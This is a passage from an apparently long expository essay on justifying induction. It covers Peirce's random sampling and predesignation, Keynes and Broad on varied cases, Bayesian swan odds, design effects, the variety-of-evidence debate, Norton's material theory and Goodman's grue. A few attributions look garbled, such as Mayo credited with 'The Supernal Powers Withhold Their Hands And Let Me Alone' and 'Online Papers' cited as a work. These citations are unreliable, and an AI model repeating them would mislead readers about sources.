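In 1996 the philosopher Patrick Maher published a further criticism, which applies even when the draw is fair. The first step gives the probability that a sample is representative before anyone looks at it, but the investigator wants the probability after looking, and the two can differ. Suppose there are 100,000 ravens and that, as in the second of Boole's options, every possible way of colouring them black or white is equally probable. Before looking at a sample of 1,000, the investigator can be about 95 per cent sure that its share of black ravens is within 3 percentage points of the population's. If 950 turn out to be black, the investigator should still expect half of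 the other 99,000 to be black, and so should be almost certain that this sample is not representative.

Less peculiar starting points cause the same trouble. Before starting, the factory inspector who checked 300 parts from a randomly chosen machine had about an 87 per cent chance of finding a fault rate less than one percentage point from the true one. Once the inspector had found no faults, that chance was 17 per cent, because almost all the machines were faulty. So Williams and Stove still need starting probabilities. They can move from "samples like this are usually representative" to "this sample, with these results, is probably representative" only if the results leave the probability that the sample is representative roughly unchanged. This is often so when the sample is large and the investigator began with an open mind about the proportion, but counting possible samples cannot establish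 it.

### Peirce's alternative: trust the procedure

Peirce thought that an induction is justified by how the investigator obtained the cases. In *Reasoning from Samples* he defined induction as reasoning from a sample taken at random to the whole lot. In 1883 he defined a random method as one that, used over and over, would take any *set* of members as often as any other set of the same size. Since most large sets are representative, someone who always draws large samples this way will usually be nearly right.

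On this view, the arithmetic of possible samples describes how often a method succeeds. Peirce refused to assign a probability to the conclusion, because he thought that would mean surveying all possible universes and counting those in which it holds. Maher's criticism therefore does not affect him. But someone with a single sample learns only how reliable the method is, and needs further information to say how probable the particular conclusion is. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, in *The Supernal Powers Withhold Their Hands And Let Me Alone*, contrasts Peirce with Mill, who rested induction on the uniformity of nature. Peirce needed no such premise, because a random sample from a thoroughly mixed-up population will also be mixed up. If half the throws of a die are odd and the odd throws come in no order, a run of throws will show both facts.

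Peirce recommended drawing at random by numbering all the objects and picking numbers with a roulette wheel or something similar. People who choose without a device have to ignore everything that makes one object more attractive than another, and he thought this often takes more willpower than they have. He conceded that the method assumes no hidden connection between the choice and the property being studied. If a devil looked at each card in a casino and influenced which ones a visitor mentally bet on, the visitor's results would be misleading. But they would be equally misleading for someone who knew the true proportion of red cards and used it to predict the results.

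The draw does not have to be perfect. Peirce supposed that a faulty method takes members of one half of the population twice as often as members of the other half. If a large sample drawn this way has a share $s$ of the property, and $s$ is at least two thirds, then apart from chance variation the true share must lie between

$$\tfrac{3}{2}s-\tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{3}{4}s+\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

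If 95 per cent of the sampled ravens are black, then between 92.5 and about 96 per cent of all ravens are. The true share is at the lower limit if every raven in the favoured half is black, and at the upper limit if every raven in the neglected half is. The bias weakens the conclusion slightly. But if the method could never reach the neglected half, the true share could be anything from 47.5 to 97.5 per cent. An unequal chance of selection may do little harm, as long as every raven has some chance of being selected and the investigator has some idea how unequal the chances are.

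Peirce also advised drawing a second sample by a different method, since that method's faults will probably push the result in a different direction. If both samples give nearly the same proportion, it is probably close to the truth. But he warned against using this as an excuse for careless drawing, because the worst of several combined inductions has the most effect on the error.

### Naming the property before looking

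A random sample can still lead to absurd conclusions if the investigator searches it for a property to generalise. Peirce's second rule, which he called *predesignation*, was therefore to choose the property before examining the sample. To show why, he took the first name on pages 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 of a biographical index.

| Name | Born | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Baring | 1740 | 12 September 1810 |
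| Vicomte de Custine | 1760 | 3 January 1794 |
| Hippostrates | uncertain | uncertain |
| Marquis d'O | 1535 | 24 October 1594 |
| Theocrenes | 1480 | 18 October 1536 |

Peirce noted that about one person in ten is born in a year ending in zero, but three of the four people with known dates were, which would suggest that about three quarters of eminent people are. About one person in four dies in autumn, but three of these four did. About one in three dies on a day of the month divisible by three, but all four did. Finally, for all four, doubling the year of death and adding one gives a number whose last digit is the tens digit of that year, which is true of about one person in ten. For Baring, who died in 1810, the result is 3621, and both digits are 1.

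The last rule holds for one year in ten, so the chance that four unrelated deaths would all fit it is one in 10,000. If Peirce had announced the rule before opening the book, four successes would have been startling. But he found it by searching, and there are many such rules. Someone who tries 10,000 unrelated rules, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of fitting, has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits.

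Whoever compiled Jevons's second list chose the cases to suit the property. Peirce did the reverse, choosing a property to suit the cases, and this fault also shows how to read Williams's first step. For any one property, most large samples are representative. But no sample is representative in every property, and Peirce remarked that each differs from its population in countless ways while resembling it in most. An investigator who picks a property because it is striking in the sample is therefore likely to pick one in which the sample is unusual.

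Scientists make the same mistake with more sensible properties. The chemist Lyon Playfair noticed that the densities of diamond, graphite and charcoal relative to water, 3.48, 2.29 and 1.88, are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. He suggested that other elements would follow a similar law, but had to modify the formula to fit silicon and then boron. Peirce set aside the cases that had shaped the formula and found that it held for four of the remaining eight densities. To check whether chance could explain this, he compared each density with the atomic weight of a different element. The formula fitted about as often as before, so its successes were no more than chance would produce.

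Playfair's first three densities were a reasonable source for a hypothesis, but they could not also test it. In *A Neglected Argument Early Drafts* (1908) Peirce explicitly required that the test sample contain none of the cases that suggested the hypothesis. He also wanted investigators to decide in advance how many cases to draw. Otherwise they can keep drawing until the proportion happens to suit them.

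Peirce allowed that a very large sample partly makes up for searching it for properties not chosen in advance. By his calculation, an investigator who examines a sample for 1,000 properties needs about 25 times as many cases to be as safe as someone who examines it for one. For ten billion properties, 100 times as many would be enough. Few people could think of that many properties, so a striking regularity in a very large sample deserves some weight even if nobody predicted it, though four dead noblemen and scholars are too few. Choosing the property in advance still doesn't settle which properties are worth choosing, and critics of Williams raised that separate problem using Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue".

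### What a random draw reaches

Drawing a sample at random makes it unlikely to be restricted to one kind of case, even in ways that nobody has thought of. Suppose that a tenth of all ravens live in the mountains and that someone could number every living raven and draw 1,000 of them by lot. The sample would contain about 100 mountain birds, and the chance of fewer than 70 would be less than one in a thousand. The investigator does not need to suspect that mountains matter, or even know that ravens live there. Old birds and shy birds would also appear in about the right proportions. The sample can still miss rare features. If one raven in a thousand has some peculiarity, there is a 37 per cent chance that no bird in the sample has it.

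Campbell and Franklin deny that a random draw can protect against everything at once. They give the example of a field trial in which experimenters assign two varieties of seed to plots at random. They argue that experimenters do this because they already know that soil varies across a field, and that nobody randomises for the colour of the seed packets. This is partly right. If one variety always comes in red packets and the other in blue, randomising the plots cannot separate the effect of the packet from that of the seed. But it does tend to even out everything that varies from plot to plot, including drainage, pests and things the experimenters have never heard of. The experimenters need to suspect that the plots differ before they bother to randomise, but they don't need to list the possible differences. Similarly, a random sample tends to even out whatever varies among the members that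 the draw can reach, but the draw has no effect on a restriction that all of those members share.

Some populations have a part that can never be sampled. Peirce gave the example of a mining company that wants to know whether a deposit is worth opening but can sample only the ore near the surface. He considered simple induction worthless there. The same goes for a series of events that runs from the distant past into the distant future, since the regularity might have begun just before the records did and might end soon after them. As a substitute, Peirce proposed that if an event has not happened during a randomly placed stretch covering more than half of some period, we may infer that it doesn't happen in the period at all, and we will be right more than half the time. He called this inference excessively weak and unable to support firm conclusions about remote times without other help.

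The philosopher Ernest Nagel raised predictions about the future as an objection to Williams in 1947. A man of 65 has been alive on each of about 24,000 days. If a large sample were enough, he could conclude that he will very probably be alive on all future days. Campbell and Franklin's rule blocks this conclusion because everyone has a positive reason to expect him to die. But that reason comes from knowing about other people, not from the 24,000 days.

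The tube of balls shows that a prediction about the future can be sound even when no future cases were sampled. The observer could rely on the ball at the left-hand end because the black ball's position was chosen by drawing a number from a hat. Someone who knew that exceptional days fall at random could rely on past days in the same way. But people rarely know this about the world, and they cannot learn from a random sample of past days whether the same causes will still operate tomorrow.

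## Why varied cases count for more than many similar ones

An investigator who cannot draw at random can still look for cases that differ from those already examined. Keynes thought this was the real purpose of repeating an observation. In reply to Hume's puzzle about the eggs, he agreed that a hundred identical trials would show no more than one. But he thought Hume should have varied the trials by tasting town and country eggs in both winter and summer. Hume might then have found that some eggs were bad even though they looked just like the good ones.

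### Keynes's negative analogy

Suppose every egg Hume tasted came from one farm in one week of June. The eggs share the two features in the general claim, being eggs and tasting good. They also share the farm, the week and the hens' diet, and the good taste might depend on any of these. A *restriction* is a feature that all the examined cases share, that the general claim does not mention, and that the property may depend on.

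Keynes called the known differences among the examined cases their *negative analogy*. A good egg from a second farm adds to the negative analogy, because the good eggs no longer all come from the first farm. Another egg from the same nest adds almost nothing. One case that removes many shared features can therefore support the claim more than a large number of cases that remove few.

Learning more about the old cases can strengthen a generalisation, just as finding new ones can. If Hume knew that half his eggs came from one farm but had no record of where he got the rest, he could not rule out that they all came from there. Keynes counted a possible resemblance like this as a weakness in the argument. Tracing the other eggs to different farms would remove the weakness without Hume having to taste any more eggs.

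The number of cases still matters, because the next egg may differ from the earlier ones in a way no one has noticed. Keynes concluded that the less we know about the cases, the more attention we should pay to how many there are, and that someone who knew all the differences would not need to count. He thought that even when the count is enormous, variety persuades us most. Observers verify the *Nautical Almanac*'s predictions, which come from Newton's theory, many thousands of times a day, but the range of circumstances impresses us more than the number of verifications.

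### A thousand European swans

Broad, in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability (Part II.)*, described the danger as mistaking one law for another. After seeing many S that are P, we may conclude that all S are P when the true law is that all S *that are Q* are P. In the swan example, every swan that Europeans had seen fitted both the mistaken law, that all swans are white, and the true one, that all European swans are white.

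To find out how much another white swan should affect the choice between them, we can calculate the odds. An observation multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the probability of the observation if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The restricted law does not specify what swans outside Europe are like, so suppose that if it is the true one, half of those swans are white anyway, independently of one another. Then

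$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^{\text{white swans in Europe}}\times\left(\frac{1}{1/2}\right)^{\text{white swans elsewhere}}.$$

Every European swan is white under both hypotheses, so seeing a thousand of them multiplies the odds by $1^{1000}$, which is 1. A swan from elsewhere is twice as likely to be white if all swans are white as it is under the restricted law, so seeing ten white ones multiplies the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If an observer starts out thinking the restricted law is a hundred times as probable as the general one, a thousand white European swans won't change that, but ten white swans from other continents will make the general law about ten times as probable as the restricted one.

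Seeing white swans in Europe makes people more confident that all swans are white, and up to a point it should. White European swans can count against a third possibility, that there is no law and swans' colour is random. Suppose the general law starts with a probability of 1 per cent, the restricted law with 4 per cent, and the hypothesis that each swan, wherever it lives, has an even chance of being white with the remaining 95 per cent.

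| White swans examined, with no exceptions | Probability that all swans are white |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10 from Europe | 19.6% |
| 1,000 from Europe | 20.0% |
| 5 from Europe and 5 from elsewhere | 82% |
| 1,000 from Europe and 10 from elsewhere | 99.6% |

The first ten European swans almost eliminate the hypothesis that there is no law, which raises the probability of each law. The next 990 add very little, because the restricted law remains four times as probable as the general one no matter how many European swans the observer sees. Ten swans divided between Europe and elsewhere support the general law far more than a thousand from Europe alone.

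The less likely a swan from outside Europe is to be white under the restricted law, the more strongly a white one supports the general law. If that probability is $s$, then $k$ white swans from outside Europe multiply the odds in favour of the general law by $1/s^k$. When $s$ is 0.9, ten swans do not quite triple the odds, and reaching a factor of 1,024 takes 66. When $s$ is zero, a single white swan rules out the restricted law's rival account. Swans from outside Europe could support the general law most strongly, but they could also refute it, as the black swans of Australia did.

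An observer who has never thought of Q can still benefit from non-Q cases by drawing at random. Suppose that one swan in ten lives outside Europe and that nobody records where the sampled swans came from. If the restricted law is true, a randomly drawn swan has a 95 per cent chance of being white, so each white swan multiplies the odds by 1/0.95. About 135 white swans would raise the odds by a factor of 1,024, as would ten white swans from outside Europe. This agrees with Keynes's advice to rely on number when we do not know how the cases differ, but an observer with good reason to suspect that Q matters could examine far fewer swans by sampling outside Europe.

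Sometimes the only thing the examined cases have in common is that they were easy to examine. Keynes mentions Fermat's claim that the formula $2^{2^a}+1$ always gives a prime number. It does when $a$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, which were the only cases anyone could check without excessive labour. When $a$ is 5, the formula gives 4,294,967,297, which is 641 times 6,700,417. The four successes were all small numbers, but the claim covered numbers of every size.

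Broad accepted that no amount of variety could prove that the law has the simple form "all S are P", since P may depend on some other property Q that has accompanied S in every case so far. But if S's examined under very different conditions have all been P, any such Q must also accompany S under those conditions. He thought we could then ignore Q for most practical purposes.

### Cases that are partly alike

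In the swan calculation, another European swan does not help us choose between the laws. Usually, though, a similar case still adds some information. Ravens from one nesting site are more alike than ravens from different sites, but each still tells us something new. Statisticians measure this likeness by a correlation $r$, which is 0 if two ravens from the same site are no more alike in the property than any two ravens, and 1 if all the ravens at a site are the same in that property.

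Suppose a researcher picks nesting sites at random and examines $m$ ravens at each. If the variance for a single raven is $\sigma^2$, the total for one site has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The first term comes from the $m$ ravens taken separately, and the second from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of ravens from the same site. If the ravens were independent, the variance would be $m\sigma^2$. Likeness within sites multiplies this by $1+(m-1)r$, called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally informative.

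If a researcher samples 520 ravens from 21 sites, about 25 from each, and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 24\times0.1 = 3.4$, so the effective sample size is about 153. For a feature that half of all ravens have, two standard deviations of the estimate are 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for 520 independent ravens. Sampling another 520 ravens from the same sites would raise the effective sample size only to about 176, while sampling 520 from 21 new sites would raise it to about 306.

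The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of sites divided by $r$. For 21 sites and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 210, however many ravens the researcher catches. For one site it is 10. The researcher would therefore learn about as much from a thousand ravens at a single site, even one chosen at random, as from ten ravens drawn at random from the whole population.

The formula corrects for likeness within sites only if the sites are a fair selection. If all 21 sites are in one valley, the formula still gives 153, even though every raven comes from that valley. The researcher also can't always estimate $r$ from the sample, because this requires comparing sites. That is impossible if there is only one site, or if every raven in the sample is black, since there is no variation to divide into differences within and between sites. In these cases, the researcher has to take $r$ from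 earlier studies or from similar properties.

### Whether number counts on its own

Keynes held that new cases are valuable *only* because they may reduce what the cases have in common. He reasoned that a case already certain to conform to the generalisation adds no support. He thought a case identical to an earlier one would be certain to conform, so a useful case must be different, or at least possibly different, from earlier ones. Broad (1944), in *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)*, called the argument very obscure and could see no force in it. He left refuting it to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose book he was reviewing.

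A coin example shows why someone might side with Broad. If we know that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a machine tosses it ten times in the same way, ten heads multiply the odds that it is two-headed by 1,024, just as the ten swans did, although we know of no difference between the tosses. Keynes could reply that the tosses of a fair coin must differ in whatever makes some land heads and others tails. But then every case with an uncertain result counts as possibly different, and "only through variety" means little more than "only if the result was uncertain".

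The number of cases therefore does seem to matter on its own, but only against a particular kind of error. Examining more cases of any sort will tend to find exceptions that are scattered at random through the population, but examining more of the same cases will never find exceptions that are all in a part of the population the sample leaves out. Seeing a thousand white swans in Europe is strong evidence that black swans are not scattered through Europe, but it is no evidence about whether they live in Australia.

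### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers call the general principle the *variety-of-evidence thesis*: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Since the early 2000s, they have found exceptions. Many arise because observers and instruments can be wrong, whereas the calculations above assume that the observer sees each case correctly.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, considered an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability $\rho$, or useless. If useless, it gives a positive report at random with probability $a$, whatever the truth. After one positive report, an investigator could get a second from the same instrument or from a new one that is just as likely to be reliable. A positive report from the new instrument gives more support only if

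$$1-2(1-a)(1-\rho) > 0.$$

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2, $a$ is 0.1, and the instruments directly test the hypothesis, which has an initial probability of one half. Two positive reports from one instrument raise that probability to 96 per cent, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 92 per cent. A useless instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition suggests that this one works. If $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.5, two instruments raise the probability more than one does, to 90 per cent rather than 83 per cent.

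Faulty instruments, however, often repeat the same fault. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high today will probably do so tomorrow. Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) therefore treated an unreliable source as systematically biased instead of random. A second report from a biased source is bound to agree with the first, so repetition no longer suggests that the source works. With this change, agreeing reports from two fully independent sources always give stronger support than agreeing reports from one. Claveau still found exceptions for partly independent sources, but only when the sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable.

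Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions with fairly trustworthy sources. In one example, a source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable, and a first positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 79 per cent. A second positive report leaves it at 79 if it concerns the same consequence of the hypothesis, but lowers it to 67 if it concerns a different one. Each consequence had only a 33 per cent chance of occurring even if the hypothesis was true, so positive reports about two of them suggest that the source reports success every time. When both reports come from one source, such reversals occur in 28 per cent of the possible combinations of values in their model. This figure does not show how often they occur in practice, since real investigations are not spread evenly over the combinations.

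Reversals of this second type matter little for ravens. They can happen only if the probabilities of the consequence when the hypothesis is true and when it is false add up to less than 1. If all ravens are black, any given raven is certain to be black, so the sum is at least 1. In Claveau and Grenier's model, a report about a second raven therefore supports the general claim at least as much as another report about the first. For the claim that 95 per cent of ravens are black, a reversal would require fewer than one in twenty ravens to be black if the claim were false. Such reversals matter more in medicine, where a disease may produce a given sign in only a minority of patients.

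Later models have made the exceptions less common without removing them. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to be biased only most of the time. The thesis then failed in a much smaller range of cases and held in most realistic ones, where a biased instrument is very biased. They also criticised Bovens and Hartmann's model because, in that model, a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that repetition can also beat variety when investigators use imprecise probabilities, which need not be single exact numbers.

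Another exception can arise without faulty instruments and is more relevant to choosing cases. The philosopher Paul Horwich had explained the value of varied evidence by its power to eliminate rival hypotheses, as swans from outside Europe can eliminate the restricted law. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, showed that evidence can be more spread out but eliminate less. He compared four hypotheses about a quantity between 0 and 3. One body of evidence places the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and the other, which he counts as more varied because it is more spread out, places it between about 0.86 and 1. Under the simplest hypothesis, both results are equally likely. Under its rivals, the first is very unlikely, but the second is almost as likely as it is under the simplest. If all four hypotheses start at 25 per cent, the narrower evidence raises the probability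 of the simplest to 76 per cent, while the wider evidence raises it only to 27 per cent.

Landes's example is consistent with the swan calculation. An observer could collect swans from Portugal to Finland and still have a sample that cannot distinguish the two laws. Spreading the sample helps only when it brings in cases for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. Attempts to measure variety without reference to rival hypotheses have had other problems. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) examines two accounts that calculate the variety of a body of evidence from the probabilities of its parts. On both, the result depends on how one divides the evidence, and a suitable division can make any two bodies of evidence equally varied.

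### Cases from one place

Campbell and Franklin doubt that we should normally distrust a sample because its cases come from one place. They argue that pure reasoning cannot show that neighbouring cases are more likely to mislead than scattered ones, so any such suspicion must come from experience. In practice, local samples have mostly been reliable. People who generalised from nearby grass, snow and human blood were right about their colours elsewhere. Local samples have misled people about swans, about the moths of the English Midlands, which became darker as soot spread, and about elections, when suburbs voted differently from the rest of a country. Campbell and Franklin therefore recommend slightly less confidence in local samples, mainly when the cases are animals or people.

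Campbell and Franklin's list may make local samples look better than they are, because people tend to remember generalisations that lasted. Several of the examples also concern what is true of most cases, and a claim about most swans could survive a discovery that refutes the claim about all swans. But their main point is compatible with the calculation. Observing a thousand European swans does not change the odds between the general and restricted laws, and Campbell and Franklin think those odds strongly favour the general law from the start, unless there is a specific reason for suspicion. Someone who agrees can reasonably generalise from Europe, but observing more European swans would not settle the question for someone who disagrees.

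One of their examples shows how new information can change the starting odds. A collector has a thousand birds of a new species, all orange, and then learns that they came from a valley where every bird is orange, whatever colour its species is elsewhere. The sample hasn't changed, but a law restricted to the valley is now a serious rival to the law that the whole species is orange, and only birds from outside the valley can count against the restricted law.

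### Choosing what to vary

The thousand European swans shared countless features besides being European. For instance, someone had seen each of them, and all of them had lived before a certain date. Nobody can vary every shared feature, and most are not worth varying. By the arithmetic of the odds, a feature is worth varying when there is a real chance that the property depends on it and when, if it does, cases without the feature would often lack the property. It also matters how much of the population lacks the feature, since leaving out one swan in a million hardly affects a claim about most swans.

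Judging these chances requires knowledge of similar cases. Campbell and Franklin compare a survey of musical taste with a measurement of a new substance's specific gravity (its density relative to water). A pollster who knows nothing about musical taste should still include different regions and social groups, because opinions on other cultural matters differ between them. A chemist has no reason to repeat the measurement in different countries, because the laws of physics have not been found to vary between countries. But the chemist should vary the temperature, because other substances expand when heated.

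Keynes suggested that the uniformity of nature means only that position in space and time makes no difference by itself. If so, a change of place matters only because other things change with it, such as climate, food and ancestry. Collecting swans on another continent is useful when we don't know which of these affects their colour, because it changes many of them at once. But if the new swans are black, we won't know which change was responsible.

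The knowledge that guides these choices comes from earlier inductions, which could also have rested on restricted samples. It can still correct particular mistakes, though it cannot resolve Hume's general doubt. Keynes retells a story from the anthropologist James Frazer about the first iron ploughshares in Poland. A succession of bad harvests followed their arrival, so the farmers blamed the iron and went back to wood. Keynes thought they had reasoned as scientists do. But all their harvests with iron came from the same run of years, and a thousand more farms in those years would have had much the same weather. Anyone who knew that weather affects crops could have ploughed some fields with iron and others with wood in the same season.

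## When a few cases are enough

Chemistry textbooks give the melting point of bismuth as 271°C based on measurements of only a few samples. But someone who melts a few pieces of wax at 91°C and concludes that all wax melts at 91°C will probably be wrong. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, uses this pair to revive a question that John Stuart Mill, in his *System of Logic*, implied even the wisest of the ancients could not answer. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other matters a huge number of instances with no known exception hardly supports one.

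The swan calculation partly answers Mill's question. A few cases are enough when the general law starts out far more probable than any law restricted to the cases examined. But this doesn't explain why the odds of the general law are so much better for bismuth than for wax.

### Broad's natural kinds

Broad noticed that people trust inductions about crows, swans and pieces of silver, but attach little weight to inductions about the colour of billiard balls. He explained the difference by arguing that swans and silver are *natural kinds*, a term he took from Mill. Suppose a map had a place for every possible combination of colour, size, hardness, temperature and so on, and a dot for each thing in the world. The dots would form dense clusters with almost nothing in between, whereas they would cover the map evenly if every combination were equally common. Each cluster is a natural kind. Broad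 took the success of Barnum and Bailey's circus as evidence that people are keenly interested in oddities, and so do not simply overlook things that fall between the clusters.

We call an unexamined bird a swan only if it resembles the examined swans in most ways. An induction about swans is therefore also an argument from analogy, and the number of swans examined is only part of the evidence. Billiard balls have to be round, hard and of a certain size, but their makers can colour them as they please. If a thousand balls drawn at random from a large crate are all white, the next ball from that crate will very probably be white too, but the sample shows little about the colour of the balls in another crate.

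Broad also used kinds to explain why people usually want several cases before they believe in a law. They need to see the same large group of properties recur to be confident that they have found a kind. A chemist who already knows that bismuth is an element doesn't need this reassurance, so melting one sample can be enough to establish its melting point.

Members of a kind can differ in some features. Australia's black swans are still swans because they have nearly all the other features of a swan. Broad ranked kinds by their composition, with chemical elements first, then compounds, and then animals such as swans, which consist of many compounds in a characteristic arrangement. He thought that all instances of an element obey exactly the same laws, even when different circumstances make them look different. He therefore regarded particular inductions in chemistry as practically certain,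 given what chemists believed about elements, but found those in the biology and psychology of 1920 not very convincing.

### Keynes's limited variety

In his 1921 *Treatise*, Keynes made a similar assumption for a different purpose. His formula can raise the probability of a general claim only if that probability starts above zero, and he needed a reason to think it does. He proposed that the *independent variety* of things is limited. Objects may have countless properties, but these fall into a finite number of groups, and the properties in a group always occur together.

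Suppose, for example, that all the features of birds come from 100 underlying groups, and that each feature comes from only one group and is equally likely to come from any of them. Two features then have a 1 per cent chance of coming from the same group, in which case every bird with one has the other. The claim that all birds with the first feature have the second therefore starts with a probability of at least 1 per cent. If the number of groups had no limit, that probability might be zero. Keynes recognised that the same feature might come from more than one group, which would weaken the argument. He did not think he could prove that variety is limited, but he argued that successful inductions can make the assumption more probable if it has some probability to begin with.

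Limited variety makes induction possible, but it doesn't answer Mill's question of why one case is sometimes enough to generalise from, while many cases sometimes aren't. It applies equally to bismuth and wax, and to a sample's melting point and its shape, so it doesn't explain why some of these generalisations need fewer cases than others.

### Norton's material theory

Norton argues that no general assumption or rule could answer Mill. The traditional rule of induction has the form

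$$\text{Some As are B. Therefore, all As are B.}$$

The inferences about bismuth and wax both fit the rule, so the rule cannot explain why only one of them is good. A defender of the rule might add that the As must be uniform, but samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, so the As have to be uniform only in the respects that matter. Norton sees no way to specify those respects without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax, and if they are left unspecified, "uniform" just means "suitable for this rule".

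On Norton's view, the facts themselves justify the inference. Samples of the same element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, can take several forms with different melting points. Suppose a chemist knows that 95 per cent of elements have a single melting point and has no special information about bismuth. After one accurate measurement of 271°C, the chemist can be about 95 per cent sure that all bismuth melts at that temperature. Nearly all of this confidence comes from knowing about elements, and the measurement is needed only to find the temperature.

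A sample can be good evidence about one property and useless for another. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton describes how Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride from a few tiny specks. Mineralogists and chemists had established in the nineteenth century that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. No comparable fact limits the size of a crystal, so Curie could not have concluded that all radium chloride comes in specks. Size does generalise in animals, because an insect as big as a person would be too weak to hold itself up and could not get enough air. A few specimens of an insect species therefore show roughly how large it can be.

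Norton sums up the theory in the slogan "All induction is local". Learning more about a subject adds premises to an argument and also shows which inferences are safe. Before chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they had little idea which properties would be the same in every sample. Once they could, a few measurements were enough to support conclusions that had previously been guesses.

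Norton argues that Keynes's formula is not a counterexample, even though anyone can use it on any subject, because it gives no answer until someone fills in the probabilities. For the claim that all swans are white, those probabilities depend on facts about swans.

### The regress objection

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike. If every induction needs a fact to justify it, their induction needed one too, and someone must have learned that fact by induction as well. Norton's theory therefore seems to lead back to Hume's problem.

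In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton answers three versions of this objection. One is that each justifying fact must be more general than the conclusion it supports, so scientists would need an endless series of more general facts. Norton replies that in a mature science, support runs in every direction between general and particular facts, not only from the more general to the less general. A conclusion about bismuth may depend on a general fact about elements, which in turn depends on particular measurements of iron and lead.

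A second version is that someone who starts with only a few observations could never make a first induction. Norton answers that investigators can adopt a general hypothesis provisionally, draw conclusions from it, and find independent evidence for it later. If they find none, they have to give up both the hypothesis and the conclusions.

In the remaining version, anyone who traces the evidence back far enough will go round in a circle. Norton accepts that there are circles but denies that they are always harmful. A circle does harm if it produces a contradiction or if several incompatible sets of beliefs would support themselves equally well. He thinks scientists remove such faults by ordinary revision when they find them.

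These replies explain how a chemist can be entitled to trust the inference about bismuth. They answer Hume less well, since he could ask why the whole network of past observations is any evidence about tomorrow. Norton thinks this question has no force once we stop looking for a universal rule to justify, because justifying induction is then just justifying each inference in turn. Someone who doubts all the inferences together is unlikely to accept that. But Mill wanted to know why some inductions are better than others, and we can take the rest of chemistry for granted when we compare them.

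### Generalising from samples and from kinds

The philosopher Richard Dawid has objected that some good inductions need no fact of the sort Norton requires. His example uses Norton's imaginary dome, which is perfectly smooth and has a tiny mass resting on top. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, without making any outcome more probable than another. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes a hypothetical series of 20,000 trials in which the mass always starts to slide after 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same in the next trial, although nothing in the accepted physics justifies this.

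Norton says the experimenters can conclude that the physics is incomplete, in which case an improved theory will justify the prediction. If they remain certain that it is complete, they should predict nothing, just as a gambler who is certain that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent should ignore a run of 20,000 blacks. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton's theory overall but argues that the first option is too easy, because a theory that gives no probabilities does not make the pattern unlikely, so the pattern is no evidence against it.

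A follower of Williams and Stove would say that the 20,000 trials are enough by themselves, because most large samples resemble their population. The reason for trusting an induction about bismuth is different. Peter Godfrey-Smith says in *Online Papers* that his essay *Induction, Samples, and Kinds* defends two separate kinds of inference from observed to unobserved cases, and that what philosophers usually call induction is neither of them.

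When an investigator generalises from a sample, the number of cases and the way they were chosen matter a great deal. With a random sample of 1,000 adults, a pollster can estimate how many adults own a red coat. The owners don't have to be a natural kind, and the pollster needs no theory of why people buy red coats.

When an investigator generalises about a kind, one specimen can be enough if all the kind's members are alike in the property being studied. Random choice hardly matters, so a chemist studying bismuth can use whatever sample is on the nearest shelf. The kind doesn't have to be natural in the ordinary sense. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, imagine a factory that stamps out perfect copies of a widget. Few people would call the widgets a natural kind, but anyone who knows how the factory works can learn what each of them weighs by weighing one.

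When nobody knows what produces a property, investigators can usually use only the first method. The second doesn't require a full understanding of the mechanism, since chemists relied on the uniformity of elements long before they could explain melting in terms of atoms. But it does require some reason to believe that members of the kind are alike in that property. Without one, a single case is almost no evidence about the others, and investigators need a large number of fairly chosen cases.

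The birdwatcher with a thousand ravens has neither advantage in full, because the ravens are not a random sample and birds of one species can differ in colour. The birdwatcher's situation is close to the textbook picture of induction, in which someone simply collects confirming cases. This may be why philosophers have found that picture so hard to justify.

### Goodman's "grue"

Even a large, fair sample leaves open which of its properties to generalise. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, *grue*. With 1 January 2030 as the cutoff date, a thing is grue if it is examined before then and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue.

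Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, which means green if first examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. No emerald would have to change colour, because those not examined before 2030 would have been blue all along.

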